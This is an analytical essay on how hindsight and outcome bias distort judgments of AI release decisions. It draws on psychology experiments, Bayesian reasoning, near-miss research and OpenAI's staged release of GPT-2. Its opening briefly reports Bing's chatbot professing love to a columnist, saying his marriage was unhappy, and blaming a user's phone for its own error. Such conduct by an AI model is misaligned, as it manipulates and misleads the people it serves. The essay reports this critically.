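# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging AI release and deployment decisions

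## Release decisions and the two biases in judging them

AI developers decide under uncertainty whether to release a new model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Journalists, regulators, courts and the public usually judge those decisions once they know what followed. Psychologists have documented two errors that this knowledge can cause. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision.

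Microsoft launched a chatbot inside its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, reversed his verdict on it in about a week. He tried it early and announced that he was making Bing his default search engine, as Newser reported in *Reviewers Are Stunned at How Good Bing Is* (2023). He had noticed glitches but, by Newser's account, thought that dwelling on them would miss what the tool did well. Then users began to post its failures. Fortune (2023) described an exchange in which the chatbot repeatedly gave the year as 2022 and then produced text blaming the user's phone. Roose spent two hours with the chat function, which produced declarations of love and text telling him that he was unhappy in his marriage. He withdrew his endorsement in a column that The Irish Times ran as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after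 testing it. Here’s why* (2023). He wrote that Bing's AI in its current form "is not ready for human contact", as quoted by Axios in *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023).

None of this shows that Roose was biased. He changed his mind about the product after getting new evidence about it. Whether Microsoft decided badly is a separate question, which depends on what the company knew on launch day and what it could have learned by testing longer. According to the notes to a New York Times podcast on Global Player, Microsoft knew of occasional accuracy problems, while users ran into behaviour that surprised and unnerved them. Perhaps Microsoft should have foreseen this behaviour, but the transcripts alone cannot establish that, even though they make it easy for a reader to think it must have.

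### What a release decision consists of

A release decision is a developer's choice to publish, sell, restrict, delay or withhold a model, or to use it internally. The options differ mainly in how many people get the model and how much control the developer keeps. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. With paid access, the parameters stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps, by size or audience, with study between them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A restricted release gives the model only to vetted users or organisations. A developer may also keep the model for its own staff, or shelve it. Real launches often mix these options. For example, the Bing chatbot that reviewers praised was a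 test version, as Johnson noted in *Tech Columnist Has Trouble Sleeping After 'Chat' With Bing* (2023).

The same choice can be sensible for one model and careless for another, depending on the available evidence. That evidence includes the developer's own test results, reports from outside testers, and experience with earlier models. Some developers publish a safety framework, a policy that commits them in advance to safeguards tied to capability thresholds. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

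An assessment should also consider tests the developer could have run but didn't. A developer is at fault for skipping an easy test that would probably have exposed a serious flaw, even if nobody in the company knew of the flaw. But there is always another test to run, and delaying a release has drawbacks. A further test is worth running if it has a fair chance of changing the decision and that chance justifies the delay.

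The stakes also matter, including both the benefits people lose if a developer withholds a useful model and the harm they suffer if it releases a dangerous one. Some releases cannot be undone. A developer can patch a hosted chatbot, limit the length of its conversations or switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. The same estimated chance of harm therefore calls for more testing before an open-weights release than before a hosted one.

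To judge a release decision *ex ante* is to judge it by what the developer knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it decided. To judge it *ex post* is to judge it knowing what happened afterwards. Under the ex ante standard, a developer that avoided looking is still accountable for what it could reasonably have found out. The standard is hard to apply in practice because almost everyone who reviews a release does so after the fact, and has to reconstruct how the decision looked before the outcome was known.

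### Two routes from an outcome to a verdict

A hypothetical example shows how each bias can affect judgments of a release decision. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that releasing a model will lead to serious misuse within a year. It values the benefit of release at 10 units, whether or not the misuse occurs, and the harm of the misuse at 100 units. The expected value of release is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, against zero for withholding, so release is the better choice on these estimates. The developer releases the model, and the misuse occurs.

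One reviewer, knowing this, concludes that any competent team would have put the risk at 20%. With that figure, the expected value becomes 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −10, and the release looks like a mistake. This is hindsight bias if nothing available at the time supported 20%. Another reviewer accepts the 5% estimate and the arithmetic, but still gives the developer a worse grade than she would have if the year had passed without incident. This is outcome bias, because the outcome changed her grade but not her estimate of the risk.

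Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, drew the same distinction as a diagram with two arrows. Knowing the outcome can change the judged probability, which then changes the evaluation, or it can change the evaluation directly. The two effects can add up when a reviewer overestimates the risk and then marks the decision down again for the damage.

The misuse does not refute the developer's 5% estimate, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and a year without misuse would not have confirmed it. Reviewers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many forecasts.

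A good or bad decision can have a good or bad outcome, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | A developer tests a coding model thoroughly, fixes the flaws it finds and sells access; customers use it without harm. | After the same tests and fixes, an attacker invents a technique that no reasonable test would have revealed, and customers lose data. |
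| **Bad decision** | A developer skips its planned security tests to meet a launch date; by luck, no attacker tries the model's obvious weakness. | A developer skips the same tests; an attacker finds the obvious weakness in a week, and customers lose data. |

Judging a release decision by its results gives the right verdict when a careful developer's release goes well or a careless developer's release goes badly. It also punishes careful developers whose releases go badly and excuses careless ones whose releases go well. The second mistake is harder to notice because, as Baron and Hershey remarked, people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

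### Fischhoff's histories with and without an ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff supplied the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. The passages covered the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in psychotherapy. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each also read that a different outcome had really happened, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

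Readers who were given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among readers who believed that the British had won. False endings had the same effect. Readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among readers given no ending. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff could make, readers rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. A report that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the odds grew by a larger factor when uninformed readers had thought the outcome less likely. This matters for release decisions because the outcomes that cause scandals are often ones that the developer had rated as improbable.

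The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage on the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers told of a British victory rated this detail 5.78, those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28. Something similar may happen when an investigator opens a developer's files after an incident and finds one message raising a concern among hundreds that raise none. The message may describe a real contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the incident, but it will still seem more prominent than it did when it was sent.

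Fischhoff admitted that it is hard to prove any of this is an error when the event is unique, because nobody can say what the correct probability of a British victory was, and a reader might reasonably learn something from how a war ended. His next two experiments are stronger evidence because they asked students who knew the ending to leave it out, so learning from it cannot excuse their answers. In the first, he told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. In the second, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere, and those who had read an ending had to answer for people who had not. The gap shrank from 10.8 points to 9.2 in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

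People's memories of their own predictions offer little protection against hindsight bias. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A commentator who sincerely recalls expecting a launch to fail may be making the same mistake, and only a dated record can show whether they expected it.

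Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, lists three replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper in its online atlas. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) succeeded. It repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Both added measures of depressive symptoms and their summaries are almost identical, so they may rest on a single sample and should perhaps count as one failure. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, who had looked for hindsight bias in judgments of research findings, wrote in 2026 that researchers had overestimated how general it is, in a passage that Rubin quotes. The bias seems to be real but to depend on the task, so we can't assume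 that a particular critic of a release has it.

### Baron and Hershey's identical decisions

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to measure the direct effect of outcomes on how people rate decisions, separate from hindsight bias, so they stated the probabilities. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other.

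Twenty students read 15 such cases, with matching versions spread far apart, and rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to evaluate "the quality of thinking that went into it". The physician's decision to perform the bypass averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. They gave the two versions equal ratings in 46.4% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44.3% and rated the failure higher in 9.3%. Many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which would have hidden part of the effect.

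The researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but they too had rated successes higher.

Participants reading a medical story might imagine that the doctor knew more than the text revealed, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also judged the cautious choice by what would have happened if he had gambled. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 when it would have won. A developer that holds a model back is like the man who takes the $200, except that no one finds out what would have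 happened if it had released the model.

The last of the five experiments paired poor reasoning with a good outcome and good reasoning with a bad one. Participants imagined a fellow student drawing cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the student draws red from the unknown deck and switches to the ordinary one, although the red card was a reason to stay, then draws red again. In another, the student draws black from the unknown deck and switches, which is the right response, but draws black again. Knowing the second result made 13 participants more willing to let the lucky student choose for them and 1 less willing. For the unlucky student, who had reasoned better, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

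Baron and Hershey's main suggestion was that outcome bias comes from overusing a good rule. In ordinary life people rarely know what a decision-maker knew, so it makes sense to judge the decision by its result, but they keep doing this even when they have been told everything relevant. Baron and Hershey also suggested that a bad result, such as a patient's death during surgery, draws attention to the arguments against operating. Their data supported this second explanation in some cases but not in others.

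Twenty students are a small sample for such a well-known result, so Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong, which had also successfully replicated Fischhoff's work, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered the study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each participant saw only one version of the case, as a member of the public would.

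| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Effect size (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.94 to 1.26 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.93 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two means in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The corresponding figures for the original experiment are 0.53 and 0.21, though Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because the original participants saw both versions. The new study used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so its results don't show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both.

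Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count in evaluating the decision. Most of the others may have understood "evaluate the decision" to include how it turned out, which would explain part of the gap among them. But the 44 showed the gap too (d = 0.64, with a wide interval from 0.21 to 1.08). A review panel that grades releases would do well to say in advance whether it is grading only the decision or also how it turned out.

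The bypass result also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, with mean ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. As printed there, the question gives the failed operation a lower risk of death (2% against 8%), which should have raised its rating. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a preregistered attempt to reproduce a related effect, that of chance outcomes on how ethical a decision seems, but its main analysis did not find the effect.

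### From operations and wars to AI releases

A brief search found no experiment that tests either bias in people judging AI release decisions, so applying the biases to these decisions relies on analogy. In related work, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws on both biases to study how people adjust their trust in automated systems. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) has AI models, rather than people, judge dilemmas in which a software decision precedes a major outage that it may not have caused.

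The closest human evidence concerns company directors. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies, with 1,729 participants in total, on how legal professionals assess a director's conduct before a bankruptcy. Those who knew of the bankruptcy found it more foreseeable and judged the director's actions more harshly than those who did not. This is close to the situation of a regulator reviewing a launch, because in both cases a trained reviewer judges a business decision that had a bad result. Earlier research on jurors and judges is less consistent, as Strohmaier and colleagues acknowledge. Prospective jurors showed hindsight bias in an experiment on liability for a flood, but in another study judges managed to disregard what a police search had found when they assessed whether the police had had grounds for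 it.

The analogy with Baron and Hershey's experiments is weakest in how much evaluators know about the risk. Baron and Hershey told participants the probability of death and, in the later experiments, that the decider knew nothing more. Critics of an AI release don't have this information. The developer may not have estimated the risk at all, and any estimate is usually private and often disputed. Outsiders also see only part of the testing behind it. For them, a bad outcome may be real evidence of what the developer knew or neglected to find out.

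## When an outcome is evidence about the decision

Few reviewers of AI releases know everything relevant that the developer knew. Many decision theorists would advise them to set a release's outcome aside, but that advice suits reviewers who already have all the developer's relevant information.

### The argument that outcomes are irrelevant

The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey, who quote him, make a similar argument from what a decider can know. It has four steps:

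1. People can decide only on the information they have, or could get, at the time.
2. A decision is good if it makes sensible use of that information, given how probable each result is and how much it matters.
3. People who decide under uncertainty do not yet know the outcome.
4. The outcome therefore cannot make the decision better or worse.

The first and third steps are hard to dispute. As Baron and Hershey put it, only a clairvoyant could use an outcome to improve the decision that led to it. Telling a developer to release a model only if nothing will go wrong is not useful advice.

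The second step is more open to challenge, because it settles what "good" means by definition. Its definition covers only the part of a launch that a developer could have done differently, and someone could argue instead that good deciders are the ones who get good results. But a developer can't control its luck, so a standard that includes luck gives it nothing to act on.

The four steps do not imply that reviewers should ignore the outcome, although people who accept them often add this as a fifth step. The four steps concern what makes a decision good, not how a reviewer can find out whether it was good. Winning a race does not make a horse fast, but it is some evidence that the horse is fast. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, takes this comparison from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico and uses it to argue that courts too often throw away useful information about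 outcomes.

### What an outcome can reveal about a hidden decision

Baron and Hershey divide the information about a decision into what only the decider has, what only the judge has, and what both have. Their experiments gave the decider no private information, but an AI developer has plenty, such as test results, internal objections and how long it allowed for testing. A reviewer who can't see this information can still guess at it from the outcome. Baron and Hershey thought such guesses were most useful when deciders have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew, as a developer facing a lawsuit does.

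Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to when this kind of judgment is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised existing research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. The criticism is a serious one wherever participants had reason to suspect that the decider knew more than they did. Lipshitz answered that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. He also accused Hershey and Baron of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A".

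Applied to releases, the fallacy would go like this: careless launches often cause harm, this launch caused harm, so this launch was probably careless. The conclusion doesn't follow, because careful launches might cause harm just as often, or careless launches might be very rare. *Hindsight Evidence* avoids the fallacy by making the comparison explicit. On its account, an outcome is evidence of a bad decision to the extent that bad decisions lead to that outcome more often than good ones do. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome after a bad decision divided by its probability after an acceptable one. Bayes's rule then gives the new odds that the decision was bad:

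new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is one, the outcome is no evidence either way.

In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), federal appeals judges disagreed about whether a fact discovered after a decision could help in judging it. A police officer had shot and killed a driver who reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this and a search found no weapon. The majority held that the driver's being unarmed was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help jurors decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

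The majority was right that the officer's decision must be judged by what he could see. But the jurors had not seen it, and the fact that the man was unarmed was evidence about it, because an unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if drawing a gun. The same reasoning applies when a developer says its pre-launch tests revealed nothing alarming. If ordinary users run into alarming behaviour within hours of launch, a reviewer has reason to doubt either the statement or the tests.

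### Careless and careful launches: an invented example

Suppose that 30% of launches are careless. Careless launches cause serious harm 10% of the time, and careful ones 2% of the time. All three figures are invented. Out of 1,000 launches, the results would be:

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless launches** | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| **Careful launches** | 14 | 686 | 700 |
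| **All launches** | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

Of the 44 harmful launches in the first column, 30 were careless. If a reviewer knows only that a launch caused harm, the probability that it was careless is therefore 30/44, or 0.68. Of the 956 launches that caused no harm, 270 were careless, so if the reviewer knows only that a launch caused no harm, the probability is 270/956, or 0.28.

Harm raises the probability that the launch was careless from 0.30 to 0.68, while the absence of harm lowers it only to 0.28. This is because harm is five times as likely after a careless launch as after a careful one (10% against 2%), but the absence of harm is almost equally likely after either (90% against 98%, a likelihood ratio of 0.92). When serious harm is rare, most careless launches cause none, so a launch without harm is weak evidence of care.

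*Hindsight Evidence* uses a more symmetrical illustration of 200 imaginary decisions. Half are bad, three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly, and three-quarters of the good ones turn out well. A bad outcome then raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%, and a good outcome lowers it to 25%. Those numbers might fit a kind of decision that often turns out badly even when it is made well. Applying them to releases would be misleading, because they make a good outcome as informative as a bad one.

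The figure of 0.68 depends heavily on the inputs. If only 1% of launches were careless, harm would raise the probability of carelessness to about 5%, and the reviewer should still presume that the developer had been careful. Concluding otherwise would be the mistake Lipshitz objected to. If careful launches caused harm 8% of the time instead of 2%, the probability after harm would be 0.35, only slightly higher than before. This might be true of a new kind of attack, which careful developers are almost as unlikely to anticipate as careless ones.

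### When the reviewer has the full record

Suppose the developer hands over its complete files, and they show that the team ran every test a competent team would have run, read the results correctly and fixed the problems it found. The reviewer already knows that the launch was careful, so the odds of carelessness are zero, and multiplying them by five leaves them at zero.

*Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who manages his children's money. He takes half of it to a casino and bets that half on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, which anyone can calculate. Whether he wins or loses doesn't help us decide whether he was prudent, because the risk is already fully known.

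Real files are seldom complete. Suppose a reviewer has read what the developer supplied and thinks there is still a 5% chance that the launch was careless, perhaps because some messages are missing. If harm is still five times as likely after a careless launch as after a careful one, learning that harm occurred raises that chance to about 21%. The reviewer should ask for the missing messages, but doesn't have enough evidence to condemn the launch.

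Even a reviewer with the full record can learn something from the outcome about how risky the release was. Suppose careful experts could not agree whether models of this kind cause serious harm in 1% or 5% of releases, and thought the two rates equally likely. After one harmful release, the 5% rate is five times as probable as the 1% rate, or 83% against 17%. The next developer to release such a model should use the higher rate. The first developer could not have done so, because the harm had not yet happened, and its decision is no worse for it.

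*Hindsight Evidence* requires two inferences before an outcome can show that an estimate was blameworthy. The outcome must be evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the error must be evidence that the estimate was unreasonable. The essay discusses a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. If the weather behaved in a way that no meteorologist could have predicted, the second inference fails, since a good forecaster would have been wrong too. If nobody knows why the day stayed dry, the result counts a little against the forecaster. Similarly, when a developer estimates a low risk of misuse and misuse then occurs, reviewers need to find out whether the attacker used a well-known trick or invented a new one before they hold the estimate against the developer.

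### How little a quiet record proves

Developers sometimes point to a run of releases without serious harm as evidence that their releases are safe. Suppose again that the true rate of harm is either 1% or 5% per release. One harmless release has a probability of 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.95 at the higher, so it favours the lower rate by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1. If the releases are independent and alike, each further one multiplies the ratio by the same amount. To favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, the developer needs *n* harmless releases, where

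(0.99/0.95)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 72.6

If a developer's risk of causing harm is either 1% or 5% per release, it takes 73 harmless releases in a row to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. Ten harmless releases favour it by only about 1.5 to 1, and a developer running a 5% risk each time has a 60% chance of getting through ten without harm. A single harmful release shifts the ratio by a factor of five towards the higher rate, which cancels out about 39 harmless ones.

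Even this calculation overstates the evidence in the developer's favor, because AI releases are not independent. A developer tends to test successive models with the same tools and protect them with the same filters, so a gap in those tests or filters may affect the whole series. All the releases then go without incident until somebody finds the gap. In the extreme case, 73 releases share one hidden weakness and either all cause harm or none do. They then count as a single observation, and the ratio is 1.04 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

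The releases also differ from one another. A newer model can usually do more than the last one, including more harm, so a long record of releasing chatbots that could barely write working code is poor evidence about releasing a model that can break into computer networks. The form of release changes too, and a developer that has only sold access through its own servers has no record of releasing open weights.

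A record may also be quiet only because nobody noticed or reported the harm. If reviewers hear of only half the harmful releases, they are comparing reported rates of 0.5% and 2.5%, and they need 148 quiet releases instead of 73. Recent releases deserve less weight because misuse can take months to be discovered.

### Near misses that pass for successes

Some launches avoid harm only by luck. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, use "near miss" for a good outcome that depended on chance. For example, a friendly researcher might happen to find a flaw in a model's safeguards before a criminal does. Nobody is harmed, so a simple tally would count the release as a success.

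People tend to count near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which the mission survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and the ratings in both versions differed significantly from those after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that organisations waste a chance to learn when they fail to hold managers to account for near misses.

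Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments tested what people do after learning of a near miss. In one, all participants received data on failures, but only one group also received a final paragraph about near misses, as screenshots in the online supplement show. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information chose a riskier option because the situation felt safer to them.

Taking the bigger risk might have been reasonable learning, because someone who hears that earlier missions survived could conclude that failure is less likely than the data suggest. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and found that participants felt less danger but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. A person who accepts the same probability and faces the same stakes has no new reason to take the bigger risk.

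A later study of hurricanes found much the same. *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior* (Sundali, Safford and Croson, 2012) reports that people in that study were less likely to buy flood insurance for a house that had escaped damage in a hurricane, and less likely to evacuate one that had come through past storms unharmed. The hurricane researchers wrote that participants had not revised the probabilities but "simply felt differently" about them. In Sundali and colleagues' own data, from roulette players in a Nevada casino, some players became more likely to bet on the near-miss numbers after a number next to theirs had won, and others became less likely. Almost winning a bet is different from almost suffering a disaster, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone reacts to near misses in the same way.

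How a near miss is described also seems to affect how people judge it. Tinsley and colleagues report, in an abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon-Merrill (2020), the Dillon of the earlier papers, adds that people with different near-miss experiences judge the same facts about costs and risks differently. She suggests that it can help to change how the facts are framed, by presenting a near miss as a sign of vulnerability or of resilience. A developer could describe the researcher's lucky discovery as proof that its reporting system works, or could say just as accurately that for some weeks anyone could have got past its safeguards.

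Reviewers can apply the same arithmetic to near misses as to harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that 30% of careless launches and 6% of careful ones lead to a near miss. The ratio is again five, so a near miss raises the probability of carelessness from 0.30 to 0.68, exactly as harm does. Near misses are three times as common as harm on these figures, so they give reviewers more cases to learn from, provided that reviewers hear about them.

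Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). He found that NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak, and that reporting improved when it put more emphasis on safety over other goals. If AI developers behave similarly, the ones with the fewest reported near misses could include some of the most careless.

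### When a judge may use the outcome

A judge may use an outcome to settle an open question of fact, such as what the developer knew, whether its tests were any good, or how large the risk was, but the outcome doesn't help decide how much risk is worth accepting. *Hindsight Evidence* compares a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives doesn't show which treatment struck the right balance between cost and benefit. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks a model's usefulness did not justify a 5% risk of misuse needs a reason other than the fact that misuse occurred.

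The outcome should also carry less weight when better evidence is available. The essay gives the example of a witness who says the red car ran the stop sign, whose testimony is worth little once the court has a video of the accident. Test logs and dated messages are the closest equivalent to that video for a release decision. A reviewer who can get them should read them before drawing conclusions from the harm. If a developer refuses to hand them over, the reviewer has to rely more on the outcome, and the developer has little ground to object.

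The judge also needs a reason to think that careless developers produce this kind of outcome more often than careful ones. Hindsight bias can affect this comparison too, by inflating the judge's estimate of how many careful developers would have avoided the harm. It is safer to get the estimates from people who don't know how the release turned out, or to write them down before launch.

Finally, the judge must count the outcome only once. *Hindsight Evidence* points out that every negligence case involves an alleged injury, so the injury cannot make one case stronger than another. The same applies to harm when a panel reviews only harmful releases. In the invented example, 68% of the launches that reach such a panel were careless, a figure that already accounts for the harm. A panel member who starts from 68% and then multiplies the odds by five because the launch caused harm counts that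 harm twice and wrongly arrives at 91%.

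## Cautious releases called overblown: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

When a developer holds a model back and nothing bad happens, people often conclude that it worried too much. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and published in full only nine months later. The usual argument goes:

1. No serious harm followed.
2. If the model had been dangerous, serious harm would have followed.
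3. So the model was not dangerous.
4. So the caution was a mistake.

The first two claims together imply that the model was not dangerous, but either could be false. The conclusion that the caution was overblown also depends on the unstated premise that a developer is wrong to guard against a danger that turns out not to exist.

### What OpenAI claimed in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a much smaller version to the public. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. The announcement listed four malicious uses OpenAI could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing.

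The evidence for these worries was thin. GPT-2 had set records on several language benchmarks and could write a page or more of coherent text. But on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. A version that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews could generate reviews with a chosen star rating. OpenAI reported no test of whether GPT-2 could impersonate a particular person or write a phishing email that fooled anyone.

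But OpenAI's claims were modest too. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications, and it promised to revisit the subject in six months.

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement does not contain the phrase most people remember, "too dangerous to release". In *Episode #32* of the podcast Practical AI, the hosts attributed the phrase to a Wired article. People who judge OpenAI's decision by that phrase are judging a much stronger claim than the one OpenAI published.

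### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. The table uses the parameter counts from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report mostly by OpenAI staff. OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| 2019 | Parameters | What accompanied the release |
|---|---|---|
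| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

The GPT-2 release now looks more planned than it did at the time. The February announcement included no schedule for releasing the larger models, and the term "staged release" first appeared in a May update. By November, Solaiman and colleagues were writing that OpenAI had chosen staged release in February instead of publishing everything. OpenAI may well have planned this from the start, but outsiders in February could see only that it had withheld the larger models and promised to discuss the decision again.

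OpenAI also learned more between the stages, so each stage should be judged separately. In May it judged that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Students also replicated the model independently. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done.

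When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay was protecting very few people, and a critic could have cited OpenAI's own published information to call it needless. That criticism would not have been justified in February, when OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

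### The November findings

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate text from three sizes of GPT-2 for credibility, on a scale that combined clarity, accuracy and believability. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points, and the second added only 0.19. Since anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full one would make little difference.

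This was a sensible comparison for the November decision. It does not show that the February caution was needless, because in February the public had no 774-million-parameter model to use instead and OpenAI did not have these scores.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models generated propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught text from the full model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

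If 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of posts of either kind correctly, it flags 95 of the GPT-2 posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. About five in six flags are therefore wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November even though it had found that the model could produce extremist propaganda and that its text was hard to detect. It did so because the full version added little to what people already had and because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

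### Did no harm follow, and would it have?

Solaiman and colleagues described the limits of OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but very few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Such monitoring can catch amateurs but would probably miss an intelligence agency, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The search supports the claim that no serious harm was visible, which is weaker than the claim that none occurred.

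The next claim, that a dangerous model would have led to serious harm, doesn't hold when harm is rare, because even a dangerous model will then probably cause none. The caution itself may also partly explain the lack of harm, since the public had only the smaller models until November. We can't find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

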